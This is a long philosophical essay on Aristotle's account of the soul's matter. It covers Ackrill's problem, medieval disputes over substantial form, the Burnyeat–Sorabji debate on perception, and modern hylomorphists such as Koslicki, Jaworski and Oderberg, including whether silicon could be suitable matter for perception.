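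This is a serious objection, because the elements were supposed to persist while the animal came into existence and perished. Mary Louise Gill emphasized it in *Aristotle on Substance* (1989). On her reading, only some of the elements' properties survive in flesh. Flesh is warm and moist, but it contains no fire or water. We could say that these properties are what persists, but it's odd to call them matter, since nobody can make anything out of warmth.

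The objection is weaker if we give up Aristotle's chemistry. Much of the water in our bodies is ordinary water, and a calcium atom in someone's bones is still a calcium atom. So modern Aristotelians can say that the lower-level matter persists, but Aristotle couldn't say so without changing his account of mixture.

Aristotle may have had an even lower level of matter in mind. He thinks that the elements can turn into one another, as when water becomes air. If something persists through this change, it can't be water or air. On the traditional interpretation, it is *prime matter*, which has no essential properties of its own and can take on any form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute about whether Aristotle believed in prime matter. In *Metaphysics* IX.7, for example, he says only what prime matter would be if it existed.

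Prime matter meets the contingency requirement, since it could have had any other form. But for the same reason, it is no better suited to one form than another. The prime matter in wool is as suitable for making saws as the prime matter in iron. So if the soul's matter is prime matter, the proper matter requirement must be about something else, such as what has to happen to prime matter before it can become an animal.

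### What an animal develops from

Another possibility is that the matter we want is whatever an animal develops from. In *Metaphysics* VIII.4, the chapter with the wool saw, Aristotle asks what the material cause of a human being is and suggests menstrual fluid. He thinks the mother supplies this fluid and the father's semen sets it, much as rennet sets milk. The fluid exists before the child and might never have become one, so it meets the contingency requirement.

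But Ackrill points out that in the simplest cases a thing is made *of* the same material it was made *from*. The bronze that went into a sphere is still in the sphere, but a grown dog doesn't consist of menstrual fluid. Aristotle defined matter as what a thing comes from and what persists in it, and in animals these seem to be different things. This answer explains where an animal came from, but not what its soul is now the form of.

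Mingucci (2023), in *Il «Problema di Ackrill» e la «Tesi dei Due Corpi»*, rejects the two-body answer as a last defence of the view that Aristotle was a functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do and allows them to occur in different materials. Mingucci holds that form and matter can't be contingently related in a living thing at any level, even that of the elements. Mingucci proposes instead that the matter is what conception produces in the first month of gestation, a uniform stuff that is not yet alive but is "naturally and essentially brought to life."

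This fits *Metaphysics* IX.7 well, since an early embryo will become a human being by itself if nothing interferes, whereas earth and menstrual fluid won't. There is also some evidence that Aristotle thought the earliest stage wasn't yet alive. In *On the Generation of Animals* II.3, he says that early embryos have the nutritive soul only potentially until they start to draw in food. But in the same chapter he says that seeds and foetuses are no less alive than plants. So the proposal requires a stage after conception but before feeding, and Aristotle isn't very clear about whether there is one.

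Mingucci's matter can be *essentially* brought to life and still be only contingently alive, because a natural tendency doesn't guarantee its result. An acorn has a natural tendency to become an oak, but most acorns never do. Similarly, the matter could have remained lifeless, as it does if the pregnancy ends early enough. The difficulty about menstrual fluid is harder to answer. The early embryo has turned into something else by the time there is a child, and a uniform stuff isn't the body with organs that Aristotle mentions when he defines the soul.

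### Matter that has to be alive

Some philosophers reject the contingency requirement itself, at least for living things. Aryeh Kosman argued that statues and houses are the wrong examples to start from. Bronze is something in its own right before a sculptor uses it, but an animal's body is nothing apart from its work in the animal's life. So we shouldn't expect anything in an animal to be related to its soul as bronze is to a shape. The body is related to the soul more as an ability is to its exercise, since people don't lose their abilities by using them.

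Christopher Frey also thinks that an animal's body must have a soul. One reason is the homonymy principle, since an eye can see only in a living body, and the soul's matter is a body with organs. If we take this at face value, there is no soulless body to look for. Cohen, who doesn't go this far, also suggests that the flaw might be in the comparison with artefacts rather than in Aristotle's theory of the soul.

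This answer keeps everything Aristotle says about corpses. Its obvious drawback is that the body can no longer explain how an animal comes into existence. Kosman and Frey can reply that something else, such as menstrual fluid, explains that, and that there was never a good reason to expect the same matter to serve both purposes. But Aristotle introduced matter to explain change, so we need some reason to call something matter if it doesn't explain change.

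Dowd describes a further problem. If we can think of an animal's body only as a body with a soul, then it's hard to distinguish the body from the animal, because a body with a soul is what an animal is. But Aristotle clearly distinguishes them, since he lists matter, form and the compound as three separate candidates for what a substance is.

We can try to avoid this by treating body and soul as two aspects of one animal. The animal has organs and the powers of life, but these aren't two things that somebody could put together, so it is easy to see why the animal is one thing. Pfeiffer (2022), in *What is Matter in Aristotle's Hylomorphism?*, describes the difficulty that follows. If matter is an object in its own right, we can't explain why a substance is a unity. If matter isn't a constituent of the substance, we can explain the unity, but matter becomes mysterious again. Two-body answers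 are open to the first objection, and Kosman's answer is open to the second.

### Necessarily but not essentially alive

Dowd thinks that both sides have misread Aristotle in assuming that an animal's body is *essentially ensouled*. This could mean only that something counts as an animal's matter when and only when it has the animal's form. That is true but uninteresting, because bronze likewise counts as the matter of a statue only while it has the statue's shape. It could also mean that the body never exists without a soul, which Dowd is willing to accept too. But he denies that having a soul is part of *what it is* to be that body.

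Aristotle certainly recognises this distinction. He thinks every human being must have the capacity to learn grammar and the capacity to laugh, but that neither is part of the definition of a human being. In the same way, Dowd says, a body might always have a soul without the soul being part of what the body is.

Dowd goes through the passages that seem to conflict with this view. In *De Anima* II.1, Aristotle calls the soul the essence of a certain kind of natural body, one with its own source of movement and rest. Dowd takes this body to be the whole living animal, and everyone agrees that the soul is the essence of an animal. Aristotle's comparison of the body to an eye shows that a dead body is no longer a body, but it doesn't show why. An eye can't see outside a living body, but it doesn't follow that belonging to one is part of the definition of an eye.

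Aristotle's description of the body as *organikon* may not help the other side either. Scholars have pointed out that he almost always uses the word to mean "instrumental," not "having organs." If he does so here, he may mean only that the body exists for the sake of the soul. In his view, all matter exists for the sake of its form, including the bronze in a statue, and nobody thinks that bronze is essentially statue-shaped.

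Dowd's own explanation of why the body doesn't survive death compares the body to a light bulb that nobody ever turns off. The bulb will stop glowing only when it burns out, so it will never be both dark and capable of glowing, even though glowing isn't part of what a bulb is. Likewise, we can't switch life off and on. The body deteriorates until it can no longer support life, and then the animal dies. The breakdown of the body causes the loss of the soul, not the other way round.

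This attractive account removes much of the mystery from the homonymy principle, but the comparison has a weak point. The soul, as a first actuality, is a set of powers, so it corresponds to the bulb's *ability* to glow rather than to its glowing. A bulb in working order has that ability even when it's off. If so, there couldn't be a body in working order without a soul, whether or not anyone can switch life off. Dowd mentions Timothy Robinson's suggestion that the soul might be an underlying vital activity that gives an animal its powers, as the activity in an engine enables a car to move. This would help, because an engine can be in perfect order and not running. But most scholars take the soul to be the powers themselves.

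Dowd also changes the question slightly. Ackrill wanted matter that could have existed without its form, while Dowd offers matter that we can define without mentioning its form. This may be enough if the contingency requirement is meant to let us say what the matter is, but not if we want something that could exist without the soul.

### Medieval corpses

Philosophers at medieval universities argued about the same problem in different terms. They called the form that makes something a substance, such as a horse or a human being, its *substantial form*, and they disagreed about how many substantial forms an animal has.

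Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) thought that every substance has exactly one substantial form. A human being's soul makes her able to think, perceive and grow, and also makes her a body at all. Under the soul there is only prime matter. Aquinas worried that if Socrates were an intellect joined to a body that was already something by itself, he would be two things and not one. Dowd quotes Robert Pasnau's observation that Aquinas nevertheless thought the human soul needs the right sort of body, and that God doesn't supply the soul until the brain has developed far enough.

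On this view, the homonymy principle is literally true of corpses. When the soul departs, only prime matter remains of the old body, and it immediately takes on a new form. The corpse is a new body that looks like the old one.

John Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308) thought this was obviously wrong. When an animal dies, its body remains and its soul doesn't, so the form that makes the body a body can't be the soul. He concluded that there must be another form, which philosophers called the *form of corporeity*, or bodiliness. William of Ockham, a generation later, accepted this form and held that a human being also has two souls, one for perceiving and one for thinking.

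Aquinas could reply that Scotus has assumed what he needed to prove, that the body remains. Ockham has a better argument. A fresh corpse has the same colour and shape as the animal that has just died. If these are new features that merely resemble the old ones, Ockham asks what produced them. If they are the old features, then whatever had them must still be there, because features don't move from one thing to another. Prime matter can't have a colour, so what remains must be the body.

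This is a difficulty for Aquinas. Suppose a man with a scar on his chin drowns. His corpse has a scar in the same place, and if the corpse is a new body, the water must have caused that scar. Dowd thinks Aristotle has an easier reply. Just as a car keeps its colour and shape after its engine wears out, what remains after death can resemble the animal without being fit to support life. But this reply requires that something more than prime matter survive death, so Aquinas can't use it.

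The dispute also had theological consequences. If a body doesn't survive death, it seems that the body in the tomb between Good Friday and Easter wasn't Christ's. Aquinas answered that it was the same body because it still belonged to the same divine person, but this answer doesn't apply to other corpses, including those of the saints.

In March 1277, Robert Kilwardby, the archbishop of Canterbury, forbade the masters at Oxford to teach thirty propositions. One of them was that a living body and a dead body are called "body" only equivocally, which is a Latin version of the homonymy principle. Kilwardby believed in several substantial forms. He later explained that he had only banned teaching the propositions, not condemned them as heresies. His successor, John Pecham, renewed the prohibition in 1284.

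The form of corporeity solves Ackrill's problem directly, because it gives the soul a body that can exist without it. But it undermines the unity that Aquinas cared about, because if the body is already a complete substance, the soul looks like something added to it. Scotus minded this less, since he thought that one substance could have other substances, such as the heart and the liver, as parts.

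Dowd says that if he had to choose, he would group Aristotle with Scotus and Ockham, because he thinks that for Aristotle the body is what it is independently of the soul. But he also thinks Aristotle would have rejected their argument, since Aristotle denies that the body survives death.

Each answer therefore gives the soul a different kind of matter:

| Answer | What counts as the soul's matter | Can that matter exist lifeless? |
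|---|---|---|
| Apply homonymy only to permanent loss (a suggestion of Ackrill's) | The organic body, even when it has temporarily stopped working | Not if a body that could still live has kept its soul |
| Two bodies (Shields, Whiting, Cohen) | The organic body, and also the BODY or flesh by composition | The organic body can't, but the other matter can |
| Lower-level matter (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | The organic body, and ultimately the elements | The organic body can't, but the elements can |
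| What the animal develops from (Mingucci) | The early product of conception | Yes, but only before the animal exists |
| No contingency requirement (Kosman, Frey) | The organic body | No |
| Necessarily but not essentially alive (Dowd) | The organic body, defined without mentioning the soul | It never does, though being alive isn't part of what it is |
| One substantial form (Aquinas) | Prime matter | Yes, but only with some other form, such as a corpse's |
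| A form of corporeity (Scotus, Ockham) | A body that is already a body without the soul | Yes, as a corpse |

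## Whether ordinary physical powers make living matter suitable

An axe can chop because its head is hard and its edge is thin, and these facts fully explain the power. The disposition reading rests on the assumption that ordinary physical powers, such as transparency or a balance of hot and cold, explain in the same way why some matter can perceive. None of the answers to Ackrill's problem establishes this. An animal may well contain matter that could exist without a soul, but that matter's physical powers could be necessary for perceiving without explaining it.

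Myles Burnyeat thought that Aristotle never meant ordinary physical powers to explain what makes living matter suitable. In *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?* (1992), he argued that nobody can now share Aristotle's conception of living matter. Caston recounts in *The Spirit and The Letter* that Burnyeat had been delivering the paper since 1983, partly as an attack on Sorabji's account of the eye, and that almost every specialist has since taken a side.

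### Form without matter

In *De Anima* II.12, Aristotle says that a sense receives perceptible forms, such as colours and odours, without their matter. He compares this to wax taking the imprint of a signet ring without its iron or gold.

Burnyeat asks what it would be to receive a form *with* matter. A form can't detach from one thing and move to another, so a thing receives a form by becoming like whatever already has it. A pan on a hot stove receives heat with matter, because the pan's own matter gets hot. Someone who notices the stove's warmth receives heat without matter, because on this reading she becomes like the stove only by being aware of its heat.

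Most people today would expect the stove to change something in her skin and nerves, and would expect this change to produce her awareness or make it up. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle has no such change in mind, and that her awareness is the most basic effect the heat has on her as a perceiver. His argument about matter then goes roughly like this:

1. Perceiving is taking on a perceptible form without matter.
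2. Taking on a form in this way is becoming aware of it, and no bodily change underlies the awareness.
3. So the matter of a sense organ must be capable of awareness at the ground level, and not because of some more basic physical powers.
4. We no longer believe that there is any matter like this.
5. So we can't accept Aristotle's account of how the soul is related to the body.

Burnyeat accepts that an eye has to be transparent. In *De Anima II 5* (2002), he calls transparency a standing condition of sight, which is there before the animal sees anything and stays the same while it looks at one colour after another. Similarly, a window has to be clean for someone indoors to see the garden, but the clean glass doesn't explain why she has the power of sight. Aristotle's remark that the eye's water serves because it is transparent is some of the best evidence for the disposition reading, but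 it is also compatible with Burnyeat's view, because transparency may be something an eye needs without being what makes it able to see.

The 2002 paper offers a new argument from *De Anima* II.5, where Aristotle asks in what sense perceiving is an alteration. When a cold thing gets warm it loses its coldness, but someone who uses her knowledge of grammar doesn't lose it. Aristotle thinks perceiving is like using knowledge, because an animal keeps its power to see when it sees. He also thinks that seeing is complete at every moment, whereas ordinary changes take time. Burnyeat infers that when Aristotle calls perceiving "an alteration of a sort," he is classifying it, just as we might call learning to read a sort of change without meaning that the change is the material learning is made of.

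That seems right about the word "alteration" in this chapter. Burnyeat is less convincing when he also finds it significant that the chapter doesn't mention any underlying bodily process. He points out himself that II.5 is a general introduction, and that Aristotle leaves the neutral state of the sense organs for later chapters. If Aristotle can omit that here, he can also omit whatever goes on in the organs.

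### The coloured eye-jelly

In *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, Sorabji thinks Aristotle's phrase describes a bodily process, and takes "without matter" to mean that no bits of the object enter the perceiver. Empedocles and Democritus had thought that particles travel from the object into the eye. According to Sorabji, Aristotle replies that the jelly inside the eye takes on the object's colour without absorbing any of its matter. This would also explain how we see shapes, since the coloured patches in the jelly would have shapes of their own.

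Jonathan Barnes objected that anybody could refute such a theory by observation, since people's eyes don't turn red when they look at tomatoes. Sorabji answered that the jelly is inside the eye, where nobody in Aristotle's day could have watched it.

The wax example favours Sorabji. Aristotle explains "without matter" by saying "without the iron or gold," and the iron and gold belong to the ring. Cohen points out that Burnyeat needs the phrase to refer to the perceiver's matter, which would correspond to the wax. The wax also undergoes an ordinary physical change, since the ring dents it.

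Cohen also mentions a passage in III.2 where Aristotle says that what sees is "in a way coloured". Aristotle uses this to explain why images linger after their objects have gone. If the jelly has turned red, it might stay red for a moment after someone takes the tomato away. But if turning red just is being aware of red, then Aristotle's explanation is circular, because the lingering redness is the same thing as the lingering awareness it is supposed to explain.

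Sorabji's view has difficulties too. Burnyeat objects that a jelly that had turned red would be hard to see through, which defeats the purpose of a transparent eye. Caston takes another objection from the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias, which concerns the air as well as the eye. If one person is looking at something white and another at something black, their lines of sight may cross, and the air where they cross would have to be both colours at once.

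Sorabji's view is less crude than it first sounds. Caston explains that Sorabji compares the jelly to the sea, which looks blue or grey because of what is around it, although the water has no such colour of its own. Sorabji and Burnyeat agree that the jelly's material make-up doesn't have to change. They disagree about whether the jelly is red in the same sense as the tomato, which would mean that somebody with the right instruments could in principle see the colour there.

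Even if Sorabji is right, his view gives the disposition reading only limited support. Almost anything transparent can borrow a colour, as a glass marble does when it lies on a red cloth, but marbles don't see. Sorabji doesn't claim that they do. He thinks the colouring of the jelly is only the matter of seeing, as bricks are the matter of a house, and that seeing also has a form. On his reading of Aristotle, this physical process happens when an animal sees, but the ability to borrow a colour can't be the whole reason the animal's matter is suitable.

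Aristotle raises nearly the same question about smell at the end of II.12, where he asks what smelling is besides being affected by an odour. Sorabji takes the answer to be that smelling is *also* an awareness of the odour, which suggests that it involves a bodily process as well as awareness. But the word "also" (*kai*) occurs in only one manuscript. Cohen accepts Aryeh Kosman's explanation that a scribe wrote the letters *ai* twice by mistake and a later scribe "corrected" the extra pair to *kai*. Without the word, Aristotle may just be comparing the nose with the air, which odours also affect but which can't smell. The passage then no longer supports Sorabji, though it doesn't show that nothing bodily happens in the nose.

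### Other bodily changes

Martha Nussbaum and Hilary Putnam, whose interpretation Burnyeat was also attacking, were willing to give up the claim that the jelly in the eye becomes coloured. According to Cohen, they replied that Burnyeat had shown at most that perceiving doesn't involve the particular process Sorabji described, and that it could still involve another.

This is a fair point about the logic of Burnyeat's argument, and it would be enough for the disposition reading, which doesn't depend on any particular theory of the eye. But it would be more persuasive if Aristotle had described another process. Nussbaum and Putnam suggest heating and chilling, which Aristotle discusses, along with the changes of shape they cause in parts of the body, in his treatise on the movement of animals.

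Burnyeat replies that Aristotle uses heating and chilling to explain the effects of perception. An animal sees something frightening, grows cold and starts to move. The chill comes after the seeing and helps explain the movement. He adds that heating and chilling, unlike Sorabji's colours and temperatures, couldn't explain the difference between seeing red and feeling warmth. Cohen also thinks there is no evidence that Aristotle had a different process in mind, and advises Burnyeat's opponents not to abandon Sorabji so quickly.

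Aristotle thinks each colour is a certain proportion of white to black, and Caston suggests that the sense organ takes on this proportion without taking on the colour. The organ could have the proportion in another pair of opposites, such as hot and cold. The jelly in the eye then wouldn't have to turn red for someone to see red, but perceiving would still involve a bodily change. This would also make the requirement on matter fairly abstract, since many materials can be hot and cold in various proportions. But neither taking on a proportion nor taking on a colour explains why an eye is aware of anything.

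### Needing a process without being one

Cohen has a simpler reply, which doesn't require us to identify the process. Even if Burnyeat is right that taking on a form is an act of awareness and not a bodily change, it doesn't follow that an animal could perceive without any bodily change. Winning a race isn't the same as moving one's legs, but no runner has won without moving them. Cohen says Burnyeat argues at length for the first claim but only asserts the second.

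This exposes a gap in the argument, and some evidence suggests Aristotle would fill it as Cohen does. Twomey (2012), in *Burnyeat on Spiritual Change*, notes that Aristotle sometimes seems to describe bodily changes that at least accompany particular acts of perceiving. In *De Anima* I.1, where he discusses anger and the boiling blood, Aristotle says that the affections of the soul are forms in matter, and he seems to count perceiving among them. Burnyeat has to deny that perceiving is one of these affections.

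However, the disposition reading requires more than a bodily change that always accompanies perceiving. Burnyeat reads Aquinas as holding that anyone who feels heat also gets warmer, but that the warming isn't the matter of the feeling. If Aristotle held this view too, a bodily change would accompany every perception but wouldn't explain why the animal perceives.

Touch provides better evidence for the disposition reading. Aristotle uses the state of the organ to explain why people don't notice an object exactly as warm as they are. On Sorabji's reading, the organ would have to become as warm as the object to feel the warmth, which it already is. Burnyeat regards the organ's middling temperature as another standing condition and says that "becoming warm" here means becoming aware of warmth. Cohen objects that this makes the explanation circular, since saying that a warm organ can't become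 warm would only mean that it can't feel warmth, which is what Aristotle is trying to explain. Cohen makes a related point about plants, which Aristotle thinks feel nothing because they lack a mean.

Burnyeat's 2002 paper cites a passage in *On the Parts of Animals* where Aristotle distinguishes giving off heat from being hot to the touch. So for Aristotle, heating a room is different from heating someone's sense of touch. But both could still involve some ordinary warming, so the passage doesn't remove the circle.

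So Aristotle seems to use ordinary physical differences to explain why some matter can't perceive, but it is less clear whether he thinks they explain why other matter can. An axe needs only hardness and a thin edge to chop, but he never lists physical properties and says that anything with all of them will feel or see.

### Living matter and other matter

Burnyeat also argues from the homonymy principle, which seems to imply that an animal's matter is alive by its nature. Cohen replies that Aristotle applies the same principle to copper and fire. Nobody infers from this that copper is a mysterious kind of stuff whose powers have nothing to do with its physical make-up, so the principle doesn't support the idea of a special living matter either.

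Cohen adds that Aristotle thought everything on earth, living or not, consists of the same four elements. Flesh and copper belong to one series of increasingly complex materials, and each has its own defining powers.

But treating flesh as no more special than copper could also help Burnyeat's side. Cohen accepts that the properties of a compound needn't reduce to those of its elements, because every material above the lowest level has a form that makes it what it is. Someone who sides with Burnyeat could say that the power to perceive first appears at the level of flesh, just as copper's powers first appear at the level of copper. Cohen himself sees a difficulty in the way Aristotle often describes the soul as an agent that moves the body and makes it grow, and he isn't convinced that this is only a manner of speaking. If the soul does act on the body, the powers of the lower-level matter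 won't explain everything the animal does.

So the homonymy principle doesn't show that living matter is fundamentally different from other matter. The argument that it is different depends mainly on what Aristotle means by receiving a form without matter. Burnyeat's reading of that phrase is still possible, but it has difficulty explaining Aristotle's comparison with wax, the images that linger after perception, and his claim that the sense is a mean.

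### If Burnyeat is right about Aristotle

Suppose engineers build an eye with a clear chamber at the front and silicon light sensors at the back, and it meets every physical condition Aristotle mentions. On the disposition reading, this would be good evidence that the eye is suitable matter for sight. On Burnyeat's reading, it would show only that nothing obvious makes the matter unsuitable, because the matter would also have to be capable of awareness, and nobody could establish that by measuring its other powers.

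In that case the proper matter requirement is close to trivial again, since it amounts to saying that only matter capable of perceiving can perceive. It doesn't specify flesh, and Aristotle thinks that insects and squid feel without it. So Burnyeat's reading doesn't by itself imply the stuff reading. But it removes the main reason for thinking that Aristotle's principles allow for silicon, which was that we could find out what work an organ has to do and then look for another material to do it.

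Aristotle might also have had a view about where such matter comes from. In his account of reproduction, flesh arises through a movement that comes from a parent. If matter capable of awareness can arise only in this way, a factory couldn't produce it. But he is describing how animals come into existence and doesn't consider whether such matter could have another source.

### If modern matter cannot play the role

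Burnyeat also says that Aristotle's physics is "irretrievably dead and gone," and that since Descartes we have thought of matter as having no awareness built into it. Someone could accept this and reject his reading of Aristotle, or the other way round.

Silicon is a clear example of matter as modern physics describes it, but so are the carbon, calcium and water in a human body. If such matter can't play the role that Aristotle gave to living flesh, the objection applies to our own flesh as much as to silicon.

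But people do perceive. Perhaps perceiving never needed matter with awareness built in, and we perceive because of how ordinary matter is organised or what it does. If so, Aristotle, as Burnyeat reads him, was mistaken about what a perceiver must be made of, and his mistake is no evidence against silicon. Whether silicon could perceive would depend on whether it could have whatever feature of flesh explains perception.

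Perhaps modern physics has left something out, and matter does have some fundamental capacity for awareness. But carbon and silicon atoms consist of the same kinds of particles, so if the capacity belongs to the particles, silicon has it too. If it belongs only to certain arrangements of particles, it isn't fundamental, and we would need another reason to think that those arrangements occur only in flesh.

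## What contemporary hylomorphists require of a thing's parts

In recent decades, several philosophers have developed new versions of hylomorphism for matter as modern science describes it, although Burnyeat thought that Aristotle's account of body and soul couldn't survive without his physics. These philosophers aren't interpreting Aristotle, so they can drop any part of his theory they reject. But they still have to say what a form requires of the parts it brings together, so each has some version of the proper matter requirement. Their answers depend largely on whether they think a material stays what it was when it becomes part of something else.

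### The recipe for a water molecule

In *Objects as Structured Wholes*, Koslicki (2008) compares a thing's form to a recipe and its matter to the ingredients. On her view, objects compose a further object only if they meet the requirements for a certain kind of thing. These requirements usually cover how the parts fit together and what sorts of parts they are, and sometimes how many there are. She also describes a form as providing "slots" that only certain objects can fill.

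A water molecule has one slot for an oxygen atom and two for hydrogen atoms, and the atoms have to share electrons. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom at opposite ends of a laboratory are the right kinds of atoms, but they don't compose a molecule.

The recipe for an axe is looser. Like Aristotle, Koslicki requires a hard material but no particular one, and she allows stone as well as the metals he mentions. So it seems that anything with certain powers can fill an axe's slots, as on the disposition reading, whereas only particular kinds of atom can fill a water molecule's, which is closer to the stuff reading.

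The difference may be smaller than it looks. An oxygen atom is one with eight protons, and the number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds. No other element bonds in quite the same way, so a slot for oxygen and a slot for anything with oxygen's chemical powers would admit the same atoms. Sulphur also bonds with two hydrogen atoms, but the result is hydrogen sulphide. We could say that sulphur can't fill the slot because it isn't oxygen, or because it attracts electrons less strongly and so can't make a molecule that behaves like water.

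To decide between these, we need something that has the right powers but belongs to the wrong kind. Physicists can make muonium, an atom with a positive muon where hydrogen has a proton. It isn't hydrogen by the usual definition, but it bonds much as hydrogen does. Suppose a muonium atom replaces one hydrogen atom in a water molecule for the few millionths of a second before it decays. The result is water if the slot is for whatever bonds as hydrogen does, but not if the slot is for hydrogen itself.

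Koslicki's wording supports the first answer, since she says the molecule must contain two hydrogen atoms. But chemists often treat muonium as a very light isotope of hydrogen, so they seem to classify it at least partly by its powers.

She leaves the question of which kinds of thing exist to science and common sense, and thinks we can't settle what a recipe requires without looking at particular cases. This seems sensible, but it makes the idea of a slot neutral between the stuff reading and the disposition reading. We would need to know the recipe for a perceiver to tell whether its slots are more like an axe's or a water molecule's.

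### Ingredients that survive

Koslicki thinks ingredients normally survive as parts of what they compose. A carpenter who makes a table from a top, four legs and some screws only moves the pieces closer together, which isn't enough to destroy them. The table also weighs as much as the pieces together, which is easy to explain if they are still there.

The table therefore meets the contingency requirement, as Ackrill's cupboard did. It's less clear that the argument from weight works for his cake. A cake weighs roughly what its ingredients did, apart from the water that boils off, but this doesn't show that it still contains eggs.

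Koslicki also argues that a thing's form is one of its parts. Her example is a statue that a sculptor makes from a single lump of clay:

1. The lump is part of the statue.
2. The lump isn't identical to the statue, because it would survive squashing and the statue wouldn't.
3. Anything that has a part other than itself must have a further part that doesn't overlap the first.
4. So the statue has a part besides the clay, and the best candidate is its form.

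The argument shows how independent matter is on this theory. The clay and the form are separate parts of the statue, and the clay doesn't need the form in order to be clay. Calling a form a part sounds odd, since a recipe isn't part of a cake, and a critic could deny that the third step applies when a thing and its material fill exactly the same space.

### Structures that put materials to work

Jaworski's *Hylomorphism and Resurrection* (2013) begins with a thought experiment in which someone puts a man in a very strong bag and squashes him with several tons of force. Nothing leaks out, so the bag contains the same materials as before, but it no longer contains a human being or anything that can think. Jaworski concludes that the materials have lost their structure, and that structure is a basic feature of the world that explains what things are and what they can do.

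By "structure" he means a power to organise materials, which a living thing exercises for as long as it exists, rather than a fixed arrangement like that of the atoms in a crystal. He describes this power in a chapter of *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science* (2018), edited by Simpson, Koons and Teh. The materials come and go. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which Alice drinks a cup of sweet tea. A carbon atom from the sugar passes through her gut and blood to a muscle in her arm, where it helps to supply energy, and she then breathes it out. The atom was briefly part of Alice because it was caught up in her life.

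Jaworski takes this to mean that something is part of a living thing if it contributes to that living thing's activities. Biologists identify these contributions by dividing an activity into simpler ones. Running requires a supply of blood, which requires a heart that pumps, which requires muscle cells that contract, and so on down to molecules.

Jaworski thinks that living and thinking beings consist entirely of the same basic materials as everything else, and he rejects Democritus's idea that they have a larger share of round atoms. But on his account, those materials must have suitable powers and keep them. Bricks and timber can hold up a house only because they keep their shape under pressure, and he says that an animal likewise depends on its materials continuing to behave as they would elsewhere.

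Jaworski thinks of mental activities as structured exercises of these powers. The muscle fibres that contract when someone throws a baseball might also contract in a spasm, but the person coordinates them only in the throw. Similarly, patients with pseudobulbar affect suddenly laugh or cry without being amused or sad. Parts of their nervous systems are active as they would be during a real emotion, but Jaworski says this activity lacks the coordination an emotion needs.

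Jaworski thinks the activity of the parts is necessary for an emotion but not sufficient. In his chapter for Simpson and colleagues, he says it is metaphysically impossible for someone to be angry unless the person's parts exercise their powers in the right coordinated way. This is close to Charles's view that anger is inextricably bodily, although Jaworski describes the bodily side in terms of nerves, not boiling blood.

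His account of perception is more specific. Someone looking at a ripe tomato sees patches of red, grey and white, and learns that it is red all over by moving around and noticing how its appearance changes. These changes depend on having a head that turns and eyes in certain places. He concludes that perceiving requires a particular bodily organisation. This requirement is demanding, but it concerns how a body moves and responds to light, and a head doesn't have to be made of flesh and bone to turn.

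### Whether a robot could be an individual

*Hylomorphism and Resurrection* doesn't discuss whether a robot could have a mind. It mentions robots only in the title of a paper by Hilary Putnam that Jaworski cites, so we have to infer what his theory implies about them.

His requirements on materials don't seem to exclude robots, since they don't mention flesh or carbon. The obstacle is his claim, in his chapter for Simpson and colleagues, that strictly speaking there are no artefacts, only physical materials arranged in various ways. There is no table, for example, because we can explain everything a table does by what its materials do. If the same is true of a robot, there is no robot, and so nothing there that could think.

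Jaworski counts a dog as an individual because he thinks we can't explain what it does by describing its materials alone. If engineers made something whose behaviour resisted explanation in the same way, he would apparently have the same reason to count it as an individual, and the fact that it was built wouldn't rule it out. Unlike van Inwagen, who thinks that only living things have parts, Jaworski thinks that structured things in general can have them.

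In a review of Jaworski's *Structure and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Seager (2016) doubts that this test separates animals from other things. He imagines a triangle of three steel rods joined by tight springs. It keeps its shape when pushed, within limits, and to explain why, we have to mention how the rods fit together. Geologists likewise explain a great deal by how the Earth divides into plates. Structure is everywhere, but Jaworski thinks genuine individuals are rare.

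Jaworski can answer that physics can explain the triangle's structure but not an animal's. But he admits that physics may someday explain biological and psychological structures too, in which case his theory is false. Seager points out that conscious beings would then not be individuals with powers of their own. This is uncomfortable, because whether we exist shouldn't depend on how well physics turns out to explain us. The theory's apparent objection to robots could also turn out to apply to people.

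Seager's other main criticism concerns the source of the new powers. Jaworski accepts that the physical state of the world necessitates every structure in it, and that living things never break the laws of physics. This makes it hard to see what structure adds, and the theory may be only what Bernard Williams called "polite materialism."

If, as Jaworski concedes, physical facts necessitate mental powers, then an exact physical copy of a perceiver would also perceive, so living matter has no extra ingredient of the kind that Burnyeat found in Aristotle. But a silicon body wouldn't be an exact copy of a human one, and the concession doesn't settle whether different physical facts necessitate the same powers.

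### A form that leaves nothing independent

Oderberg (2005), in *Hylemorphic Dualism*, defends a view close to Aquinas's, on which every substance has exactly one substantial form. An animal's form makes the whole animal what it is, down to the chemical elements. It is not an arrangement of parts that were already something by themselves. Oderberg says there is as much dogginess in Fido the dog's nose as in the whole of Fido. The elements in Fido exist only "virtually," meaning they keep their causal powers in a limited way but are no longer things in their own right.

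Oderberg says that mouse cells in a dish are substances, but if an experimenter puts them into a dog and they become a working part of the dog, they have no identity apart from it. A parasite remains a separate animal, however much it depends on its host, because it doesn't become part of the host's nature.

In his chapter for Simpson and colleagues, Oderberg uses the same idea to argue that an ant colony isn't an organism. If it were, the ants would be its organs, and the colony would define what they are. But an ant is an ant independently of the colony, whereas he thinks a heart is always the heart of some kind of animal, such as a lion, a man or a reptile.

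This leads him to two objections to Koslicki. He asks which ingredients a horse's structure is supposed to organise. They could be flesh and bones, cells, atoms or quarks, and each would need a different structure, so there seems to be no reason to choose one. Koslicki has a fairly good answer, because she thinks a thing's matter usually consists of objects with structures of their own. A horse can consist of cells that consist of atoms, so she doesn't have to choose.

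His other objection is stronger. If the recipe for a horse calls for a horse's heart and a horse's lungs, the ingredients already belong to horses by definition, so the recipe can't explain what makes them parts of one. This is a version of Ackrill's problem. Koslicki could avoid it by describing the heart as a muscular pump, or by listing cells or molecules instead. But we would have to be able to identify these ingredients without mentioning the horse, so she couldn't also say that being alive in a horse is part of what they are.

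### Three views of a severed hand

Koslicki keeps the homonymy principle out of her theory because she finds the ideas behind it mysterious. A table leg that comes off is still the same piece of wood. She could presumably say that a severed hand is still a hand, at least until it decays too much to fit the recipe for hands. Ackrill's problem doesn't arise as long as the ingredients can exist without the whole.

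Jaworski's theory seems harsher. A severed hand no longer contributes to anyone's activities, so it isn't part of anyone. If it has no powers beyond those of its materials, there is strictly no hand, only materials in the shape of one, perhaps with some living cells among them. He doesn't discuss the case, but this seems to follow from his view of artefacts.

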